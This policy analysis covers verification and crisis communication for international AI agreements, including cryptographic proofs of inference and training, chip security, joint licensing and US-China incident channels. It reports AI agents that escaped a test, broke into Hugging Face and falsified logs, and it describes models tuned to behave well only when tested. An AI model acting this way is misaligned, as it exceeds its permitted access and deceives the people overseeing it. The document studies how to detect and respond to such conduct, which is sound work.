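
On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Making the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

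Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve averages about nine seconds, but it still takes far too much computing to use on every request. The hypothetical site in the compute ledger uses 50 million chip-hours a month on inference, and proving all of it would take about 4 billion chip-hours, more than 50 times the site's capacity. Proving one request in 10,000, chosen at random after the operator had committed to its records, would take about 400,000 chip-hours, or 0.6 percent of capacity.

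A valid proof shows that the committed model would give that answer to that prompt, but not how the developer trained the model, whether the model is safe, or whether the data centre ran anything else. A data centre could produce valid proofs for all its declared inference while training a forbidden model on the next row of racks, so the verifier would still need the chip count and the ledger.

According to Infobae, FlashProve also cannot handle more than 1,024 tokens and does not hide the model's architecture, and the time it takes to make a proof might leak information about the weights. It covers a whole-number version of the model that always picks the most likely next token, whereas commercial services usually choose among likely tokens at random. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds that a proof checks only one token by default, and that the whole-number version's most likely token differed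 from the original model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 percent in another.

Sable, Solberg's own system, makes different compromises. The cost figures in the table use different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | About 32 billion weights |
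| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models that are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a way to prove ordinary commercial inference, including rounding and random sampling, while keeping the weights hidden. The method rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces of honest computation from five models.

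Inference proofs are improving quickly and could become cheap enough for routine spot checks within a few years, but companies have not yet adopted them. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use FlashProve in its services.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training has to cover how every change to the weights was calculated, as well as the model's output. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, which can prove one step of fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight model in about 250 seconds, but only when the step changes a small set of added weights. At that speed, proving a million steps one after another would take almost eight years, and a frontier run uses a much larger model and far more data in each step.

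Their own plan is to prove that randomly chosen parts of the run were computed correctly. The developer commits to its code, data and starting weights. During training, its chips publish hashes of intermediate results, and network taps independently record hashes of the messages between machines. An auditor later picks a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and proves that the chosen numbers follow from the committed data and weights. With 4,605 samples, the auditor would have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affected 1 percent of the numbers, and a 63 percent chance of missing one that affected 0.01 percent.

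Each proof could also add the operations in its step to a running total and fail if the total exceeded an agreed limit. This would enforce a compute cap on a declared run without revealing the model's design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training.

Nobody has built this system. Its designers wrote in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away, around mid-2029, and listed 13 unsolved problems. The first version would leave out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models like Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their weights for each token. Those exclusions cover much of how companies now build frontier models. The date looks optimistic to me only because it depends on reasonably good progress on all 13 problems.

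### Security features inside chips

The chip that does the work is in the best position to record it. Secure boot makes a chip check a digital signature on its basic software before starting, so the owner cannot load a modified version. Confidential Computing encrypts data while the chip is using it and lets the chip sign a statement of what code it is running. With both, a chip could issue a certificate that, for example, a particular program trained a particular model on particular data. If each chip also kept a tamper-proof count of its certificates, the owner could not delete one unnoticed.

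Companies already sell or study parts of this. The hosting company Tinfoil (2026) lets customers check, on every request, that the weights the server is using match a public commitment. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic announced research on similar tools to protect its weights and its users' data.

Chip security features have a poor record against determined attackers. Baker and colleagues recount that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip in 2020 despite its high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and related functions in 2024. Cloud customers mostly worry about hackers, but a treaty verifier has to worry about a government that owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory. Some flaws are permanent because the faulty instructions are etched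 into the chip, so the only way to remove them is to replace the hardware. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Guarantee processors and joint authorisation

One response is to put the security functions in a separate processor. In the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) design, a "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and inspects all the instructions and data that go in or out. It could count operations, check them against agreed rules and stop work that broke those rules. Its designers recommend basing its security on open-source designs that both sides can examine.

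Ansari compares the guarantee processor with two other designs. The first would spread about 10,000 tiny off-switches across the AI chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors, and an attacker would have to disable many of them, but all would be physically exposed. The second would use the performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest option but also the weakest, because engineers built the counters to find faults and the owner can reach them through the chip's own software. A guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of switches, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

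Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and another 4 years to get them into enough chips. If they started in April 2026, they would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Most chips made before then would need other checks.

Guarantee processors could also require permission before a large run starts. A chip would do a limited amount of work and then stop until it received a new licence, a short message carrying the right digital signatures. If the rules required signatures from both the United States and China, neither could start a large run without the other's knowledge and consent. If they required signatures from any three of five bodies, no single government could block a run, but two governments could approve a run over the objections of the rest by persuading one other body.

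The same mechanism would let a government shut down its rival's chips by refusing to sign. Long licences reduce this danger but weaken the control, since a 29-day training run fits inside a 30-day licence. Licences limited by operations rather than time avoid this problem. Negotiators could also require licences only when thousands of chips train a model together, so that a dispute would not cut off a hospital's AI services. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which a country's own designated chips issue its licences and the verifier monitors every request. The verifier would learn about each large run but could not stop it.

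### Distrust of the hardware

In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American claims that Nvidia had the technology to track its chips and switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches. A treaty that required licences for AI chips would openly create a power to switch them off, and China would have to believe that only the agreed signatures could activate it. The United States would have similar doubts about certificates from chips that Huawei designed and made.

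Either government could look for a backdoor, a hidden function that lets someone bypass a chip's security. Engineers grind away the chip's layers, up to 100 in a modern chip, photograph each one with an electron microscope and compare the images with the declared design. This destroys the chip. To have a 95 percent chance of finding an alteration present in 1 percent of chips, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 chips, or $9 million worth of H100s. That is affordable, but the test only shows that the chips match the design. Someone also has to check that the design contains no backdoor, and Nvidia and Huawei guard their designs closely.

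Baker and colleagues think it may be enough to inspect a small, dedicated security module with a published design, as long as inspectors confirm that it controls the rest of the chip. An engineer told them that secretly changing an existing design would normally leave a paper trail and involve many people at the manufacturer, any of whom could report it. A government that controlled the manufacturer could make both kinds of exposure less likely.

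Trusted clusters also have this problem. To repeat work exactly, a verifier may need the same type of chip as the developer, and a backdoor in that chip could make a false record appear to match. The verifier could instead ask the developer to adapt some of its code for chips from a supplier the verifier trusts, but the verifier would have to accept small rounding differences. Simulating the suspect chip on trusted hardware would be more exact but about 10,000 times slower, so it would work only for very small samples.

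### Is the tested model the one in use?

Safety tests are of little use if a company can test one model and deploy another. All the methods above can help to prevent this, and the procedure is much the same for each:

1. The developer commits to a model's weights.
2. Evaluators test the model and record the commitment with their results.
3. The verifier picks some of the deployed model's answers at random.
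4. A trusted cluster, a cryptographic proof or a chip's attestation confirms that the committed weights produced them.

Evaluators also need to know that they tested the committed model, particularly if they can only send it questions over the internet. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot train the model to pass them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing its weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. Liang and colleagues measured these operations separately, so a complete proof would take longer.

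A company can still mislead evaluators when the commitment matches. It can change a model's behaviour without changing the weights by giving it different hidden instructions or tools, so the commitment should cover those too. It could also train the model to behave well when it recognises a test, which the commitment would not reveal because the tested and deployed weights would be identical. If the proof covers a whole-number version of the model, evaluators need to test that version, because it sometimes gives different answers from the original.

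Any update to a model changes its hash, but inspectors cannot tell from the new hash whether the company fixed a small fault or taught the model a dangerous skill. The agreement would have to specify which updates need new tests. Repeating every test after each change would be slow for companies that update their models every few weeks, but a shorter set of tests for minor updates would tempt companies to describe major updates as minor.

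### How ready the methods are

Re-running work is the most practical choice for an agreement in the next year or two, because it works with existing chips and a trusted cluster needs guards and good procedures more than new science. Proofs could then take over some checks of inference, so developers would not have to bring their weights to a trusted cluster for those checks. The readiness ratings are rough judgements for December 2026.

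| Method | What it can establish | Main difficulty against a rival state | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running inference | The declared model gave the declared answers | Both sides must trust the cluster and its chips | Software exists; rival states have yet to build a shared cluster |
| Re-running training | The declared steps produced the declared weights | False records, especially for reinforcement learning | Tested on adapting existing models, not on frontier runs |
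| Proofs of inference | The committed model gives a particular answer | High cost; most systems need a whole-number version of the model | Working prototypes, including one for a 400-billion-weight model |
| Proofs of training | A declared run followed its declared method and stayed under a compute cap | Thirteen unsolved problems, and no coverage yet of reinforcement learning | Design only; mid-2029 by its designers' estimate |
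| Secure boot and Confidential Computing | Which code and model a chip ran | The owner can attack the chip physically; the supplier may have built in a backdoor | On sale, but not secure enough to rely on alone |
| Guarantee processors and joint licences | Chips did only work that the agreed parties had authorised | Power to shut down a rival's chips; older chips lack the feature | Needs research; widespread use between late 2031 and 2034 at best |

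## Crisis channels and incident notification

Re-running a step of a training run takes hours, and an inspection takes days. A government that finds a foreign AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) inside a hospital network may have to decide much sooner whether a rival sent it. The other government can use a crisis channel to say at once that the agent escaped from a test, and to explain how to recognise the agent and what is being done to stop it. The explanation may be false, but it gives officials a claim to check before they retaliate.

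Such a channel would also help under an agreement to limit AI. A power cut at a monitored data centre can look like tampering with the sensors, and reporting it quickly may prevent an accusation of cheating.

### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. The following June, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum that set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". It specified a cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and made each government responsible for getting messages to its leader promptly. The link carried only text, which gave leaders time to think and avoided misheard words. Each side wrote in its own language.

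That last duty proved harder than it looked. The link had been in service for nearly four years when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used it in a crisis on 5 June 1967, the morning the Six-Day War began. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, later recalled being surprised to learn that the line ended in the Pentagon, and said he had to order a connection to the White House.

Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson told Kosygin over the link that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders who saw them on radar might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. But Kosygin also used the link that week to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

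A hotline built for reassurance is of little use to leaders who want to frighten an opponent. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the American and Soviet leaders used the hotline to argue about a ceasefire, but the most alarming message, Leonid Brezhnev's warning that Moscow might act alone, went through the Soviet ambassador in Washington. The United States then raised the alert level of its forces around the world without explaining this to Moscow, expecting Soviet intelligence to notice.

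### Agreements on what to report

The 1963 memorandum did not require either side to send messages, but the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, signed in September 1971, did. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. It also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. Each side had to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave its own territory in the other's direction.

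Two features of that agreement would suit AI. The duty to report covers unexplained events, so a government cannot wait until it has finished investigating. A state that sees something on its radar that it cannot identify also has to tell the state it suspects.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with US and Soviet warships and aircraft that harassed each other. It required captains to keep a safe distance when they followed the other side's ships, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The navies exchanged information about collisions and other incidents through their attachés, and met every year to review them. These meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact stopped. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said violations were far less frequent than in the 1960s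 and early 1970s. But the agreement did not settle legal disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed.

Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl in April 1986, before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident. Governments responded within months by negotiating a convention with a wider duty to notify. It requires a state to tell others about a nuclear accident if radioactive material may cross a border and affect another state's safety. The duty depends on the possible effect abroad, which a government can judge before it knows the cause.

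### Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had many routine notices to exchange and did not want to send them through their leaders. In September 1987 they agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviet Union put the other in its Defence Ministry. Staff work around the clock and send written notices over dedicated satellite links.

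The centres rely on fixed formats. A notice of a missile launch, for example, gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. Staff fill in the same fields each time, so they can translate a notice quickly and see at once if something is missing. Under a 1988 agreement, each side notifies the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range missile. The centres also carried the notices that inspectors sent before visits under the INF Treaty. The New START notifications counted by the Federation of American Scientists average about six a day.

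The practice has continued even when relations were very bad. In November 2024, Russia notified the United States about 30 minutes before firing a new type of intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. The missile could have carried nuclear warheads, so even such short notice was useful.

A notice has to reach the people on watch. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews.

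### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but the record is poor. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them. Kurt Campbell, then the top White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

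The problem was Chinese practice, not the equipment. Beijing tends to grant military contact when relations are good and withdraw it in protest. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks, including those on safety at sea. Chinese officers also have little authority to speak in a crisis before the Communist Party leadership has agreed on a position.

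The United States and China also have different interests in safety rules. American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast far more than Chinese ones do near America's, and many Chinese strategists think better rules would only encourage these American operations. The Soviet Union had less reason to object, because the Soviet and American navies followed each other around the world.

Contact does sometimes help. In October 2020, after intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an American attack, General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not planning one. Contacts have also improved recently. US and Chinese officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November 2026, and a working group on safety at sea met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation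 of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished.

AI incidents may be easier to discuss than surveillance flights because companies in both countries build agents that could escape. But most widely reported cases so far involve American companies, so the United States would probably send most of the early notices.

### The September 2026 channel

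On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He had just met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet accepted the proposal.

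It accepted within the week. After President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese text says "AI incidents" but otherwise describes the channel in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

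That one sentence is all the two governments published about it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) adds that nobody on the Chinese side had clearly taken charge of the line, that the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious, and that Beijing did not want Washington to set the definition alone.

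The announcement followed a near miss in the spring of 2026, when US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo, as CNN reported in September and Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* recounts. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake. Huxiu suggests that CNN's story, published two days before Bessent's proposal, helped create the channel. The timing fits, but neither government has linked the two, and Trump and Xi had already discussed an AI dialogue in May.

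A line for AI incidents might not have helped with the ship, because the Americans thought they had good intelligence and did not know they were having an AI incident. An ordinary question about the cargo, sent through a channel that Beijing usually answered, might have helped. An AI line therefore needs a connection to the military crisis lines. The two governments agreed in September to speed up their work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

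There is little sign yet of a working channel. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen that month, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The governments scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but neither appears to have announced a result. They have not publicly named the offices that would run the line or reported any messages sent over it.

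### A standing dialogue and its staff

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has the most developed public plan for filling in the details. Its paper by Godek and Elmgren, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a permanent body that would agree on definitions, share routine information about risks and incidents, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Existing military communication lines would handle AI problems in the physical world, such as an autonomous drone that strays towards the other side's ships.

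Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the US-China talks on safety at sea. They argue that such talks last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. Beijing cancelled the maritime talks, among others, in 2022, so a regular timetable does not guarantee that talks will continue. The maritime talks later resumed, but the first US-China dialogue on AI, which met in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of American administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing. Generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the dialogue, and they had neither the technical means to assess frontier models nor authority over them.

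The Asia Society finds the same gap on both sides today. The US government's main AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), understands the models but cannot give orders to companies. The Treasury leads the talks with China but has few staff for them and little background in AI. In Beijing, several ministries, the security services and the army share responsibility, and none is clearly in charge of assessing the most advanced models. Each end of an incident line would need at least two kinds of people: those who can understand a technical report and those who can reach a minister at any hour.

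Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist, told VOA that the line would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that both leaders should be told quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

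### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. VOA, citing Reuters, says that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal.

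Whether the United States would have had to tell China depends on what triggers the duty to notify. The table gives rough judgements for four possible triggers, applied to the two real incidents and an imaginary one.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Australian portal | Agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country | Yes | No | Yes |
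| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| A threat to national security | Arguable | Arguable | Probably |
| The other country could mistake it for an attack | Only if agents reached Chinese systems | No | Yes |

Triolo thinks the first trigger is likely. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, thinks the governments would focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack on a hospital. The third trigger is in Bessent's words. The last is closest to the worry of Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, who sees no clear way for either government to assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack.

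A trigger that is too sensitive would overload the line with trivial notices. According to Huxiu, a British research group recorded 306 incidents of AI systems slipping out of control in July, or about ten a day. A duty officer who gets ten trivial notices a day will soon stop reading them carefully. A better rule might require notice when an agent has entered systems outside its developer's control without permission and the developer cannot quickly rule out that it has reached the other country. The Hugging Face case would probably qualify under that rule, because nobody could rely on the logs in the first few hours.

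OpenAI's engineers and Hugging Face's security staff would have to know first, since only they could stop the agents and see what the agents had touched. They would need to call a federal office that is open all night. Technical staff there, perhaps from CAISI, would check the report against the trigger and draft the notice, and an official with authority to contact Beijing would approve it. If each stage took an hour, the notice would go out about four hours after discovery. A Chinese duty officer would acknowledge it and ask network operators to search for the agents. The table lists what the first notice might contain.

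| Send within hours | Withhold |
|---|---|
| When the incident began, and whether the agents are still running | How the agents got out |
| That they were in a company's test and no government sent them | What the test was for |
| Which outside systems they entered, and which nobody has checked yet | Security flaws that others could still exploit |
| How to recognise their traffic | How investigators detected them |
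| A contact, and the time of the next update | Model weights, customers' names and data |

This would satisfy Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, who told Global Times that cooperation need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. The claim that no government sent the agents is hard to prove. The best evidence for it is in the company's internal records, but these contain most of the secrets in the right-hand column, and the agents had tried to falsify them. The first notice should therefore mark what is confirmed and what is a guess, and the sender should be able to correct it later without embarrassment. Beijing could check parts of the notice independently, such as whether the traffic stopped when Washington said it would.

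An escape from a classified test would be harder to report. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary, classified testing by American security agencies of how well frontier models can hack. If a model escaped from one of these tests, even a minimal notice would reveal the test's existence to a rival, and an assurance that no government had sent the model would be much less convincing.

### How notification can fail

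A government cannot report incidents that its companies have not told it about. Triolo says both countries would first need rules that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is too slow for a crisis line, and the law may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. China's cybersecurity rules are faster, and since November 2025 they have given most network operators four hours to report a significant incident. But those rules were written for attacks on networks in China, and may not cover a Chinese company whose agent breaks into a foreign network.

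Silence and lies are closely connected. Suppose a government finds a foreign agent in its power grid and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent. It expects the other side to report 90 percent of real accidents, and to send a false "accident" notice in half of all attacks. If a notice arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19 percent

If none arrives, it rises to

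(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 68 percent

The figures are invented, but they illustrate a drawback of a reliable line. The more reliably a state reports its accidents, the more threatening its silence becomes, even if a company just failed to call or an official was asleep. If the other side reported only 10 percent of accidents, silence would leave the estimate at about 19 percent, lower than before. An acknowledgement ("we have received your question and are looking into it") would prevent some dangerous guesses, and a state should be able to send one without admitting anything.

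False notices would do less damage if the sender later had to support them with evidence. Godek and Elmgren's post-incident reviews would help, since a state that repeatedly called its attacks accidents would have to invent evidence each time. One false notice might still give an attacker a few valuable hours, so the receiving government should isolate the affected systems regardless of what the sender claims.

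Leaks are a more ordinary danger. A leaked notice could move the share price of a company it names, or help criminals exploit a weakness it describes before anyone has fixed it. Companies that expect leaks will delay their reports or leave things out. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two governments could limit each notice to a short list of named recipients and agree on when either may publish it.

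Speed may be the hardest problem. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes the fear that, after a provocation, two countries' automated systems could respond to each other and escalate too fast for people to intervene. The four-hour notice in the Hugging Face example would arrive far too late. Governments could save some time by letting duty officers send a standard first notice without a minister's approval, and by having computers exchange basic alerts automatically, though a compromised computer could send false ones. A rule that automated defences may block and disconnect, but never strike back without a human order, would probably do more good than a faster hotline.

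### Drills and routine traffic

Washington and Moscow took turns testing their hotline every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Russians sent Chekhov. The tests exposed faults before a crisis and kept translators in practice. Regular testing was needed because accidents could cut the line, as when a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable.

Routine messages make a crisis channel easier for people to use. Staff at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle so many routine notices that an unusual one stands out, and receiving a message doesn't commit anyone to anything. In Beijing, by contrast, answering an American call in a crisis has been a political decision. An AI channel would be easier to answer if it already carried daily test messages, corrections to earlier reports and changes of contact details. It could also carry advance notice of risky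 tests, as the missile agreements require for launches. A company about to test thousands of hacking agents could give the dates and a way to recognise their network traffic, so that the other government could identify any that escaped.

Drills should begin at inconvenient hours and use a made-up incident with missing information. They should measure how long it takes to reach someone who can make a decision, the step that failed in the Pentagon in 1967. Each side could run most of these exercises alone, and American officials could begin by testing the AI companies' phone numbers. Joint drills need Beijing's agreement, and it may cancel them during the next dispute, as it did the maritime talks in 2022. The two governments could reduce that risk by having technical staff handle the daily test messages, separately from the ministers' meetings that tend to get cancelled.

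## From a suspicious finding to a response

Suppose a data centre has declared that it uses its chips only to answer customers' requests, but its power meter records the regular fluctuations typical of a training run. Officials could ask about it over an incident channel within the hour, but a reply would not establish whether the site had broken the agreement. The parties need an agreed procedure for deciding that, and a response they can carry out before the violation is complete.

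### From an alarm to a finding

The easiest step is to ask the operator a technical question. Many alarms should end here, with an innocent explanation that the verifier can confirm. If the answer is unconvincing, the verifier asks for the job records from the night in question, checks them against the hashes the operator sent at the time, and reruns a sample of the work on a trusted cluster.

Baker and colleagues would also sample more of the suspect site's work and interview more of its staff. They compare this with the IAEA's practice of re-establishing a nuclear plant's whole inventory when its records look wrong. The process is slow and costly, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.

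Next, inspectors make a special visit to count racks and trace cables. If they are still in doubt, the compliance tests could report more than "yes" or "no". A few kilobytes of output might be enough to settle the question, but might also leak an algorithm. Baker and colleagues therefore propose widening access gradually, starting with the inspected party's own employees and letting foreign inspectors read the code only as a last resort.

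The technical staff then write down what they have established and which innocent explanations they could not rule out. Governments decide whether this amounts to a breach and who is responsible, since a company may have cheated without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest using the duty to report as a test of whether the government was involved. A government should normally notice a violation on its own territory before foreigners do, so its silence suggests involvement. This is fairly weak evidence, because an incompetent regulator would also be silent, and a guilty government could report a company as a scapegoat once it expected discovery.

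### How much an alarm proves

Suppose that 1 percent of parties cheat in a given year, and that a monitoring method raises an alarm for 80 percent of cheats and 5 percent of honest parties. Out of 10,000 parties, 80 of the 100 cheats would set off the alarm, but so would 495 of the 9,900 honest parties. The chance that a party with an alarm is cheating is

80 ÷ (80 + 495) ≈ 14 percent

Now add a second, independent method with the same error rates. Both alarms would go off for 64 cheats and about 25 honest parties:

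64 ÷ (64 + 25) ≈ 72 percent

These results depend heavily on how likely cheating was assumed to be at the start. A government that already put the chance at 20 percent would raise it to 80 percent after a single alarm. Two governments can therefore see the same alarm, reason correctly and disagree about whether to act.

The second calculation also assumes that the two methods' false alarms are independent, but one software update could change a site's power use and its network traffic on the same day. If half of each method's false alarms came from shared causes like this, about 254 honest parties would set off both alarms, and there would be only a 20 percent chance that a party setting off both was cheating.

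### Are six layers of verification independent?

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. If each layer independently caught 80 percent of cheats, a cheat would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of escaping all six (0.2⁶). But if one cheat in ten finds a method that defeats every layer, the overall chance of escape is at least 10 percent, however many layers there are.

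Several weaknesses would affect more than one layer at once.

| Shared weakness | Layers affected |
|---|---|
| Chips missing from the inventory | Network taps, sensors, and security features that older chips lack |
| A hidden flaw in a common type of chip | Security features, and any check that re-runs work on the same type of chip |
| A small, loyal, closely watched team | Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence sources |
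| A government that shuts out the verifier | All except national intelligence |

Missing chips are probably the most serious of these. Nobody can install a tap or a sensor at a site they don't know about. Chips that block forbidden work would help, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such chips are only a partial backup for the other layers, because someone first has to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older chips, by less technical means.

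On the other hand, the layers can strengthen one another. Every engineer who helps a state evade the technical layers is another possible whistleblower.

The six layers are probably equivalent to about three independent ones: a technical group that depends on the chip inventory, a group that depends on employees, and intelligence work that needs nobody's permission. Three independent layers that each caught 80 percent of cheats would still miss only 1 in 125. More layers also bring more false alarms. With six independent methods, each year 26 percent of honest parties would set off at least one alarm. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends combining tools that make up for each other's weaknesses, which matters more than the number of tools.

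### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Each side was allowed to build large early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inland might guide a nationwide defence. The two governments discussed suspected breaches in the Standing Consultative Commission, which included experts from both sides and had no judge or power to punish.

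In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The US representative on the commission told his Soviet counterpart that the radar violated the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately admitted in September 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar was an early-warning radar. A month later, he told the Soviet parliament that it was an "open violation" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) explains that the Soviet Union had built it inland to save money, because the permitted site in the far north had harsh weather and no infrastructure. American hardliners were right about the breach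 but apparently wrong to see it as preparation for fighting a nuclear war.

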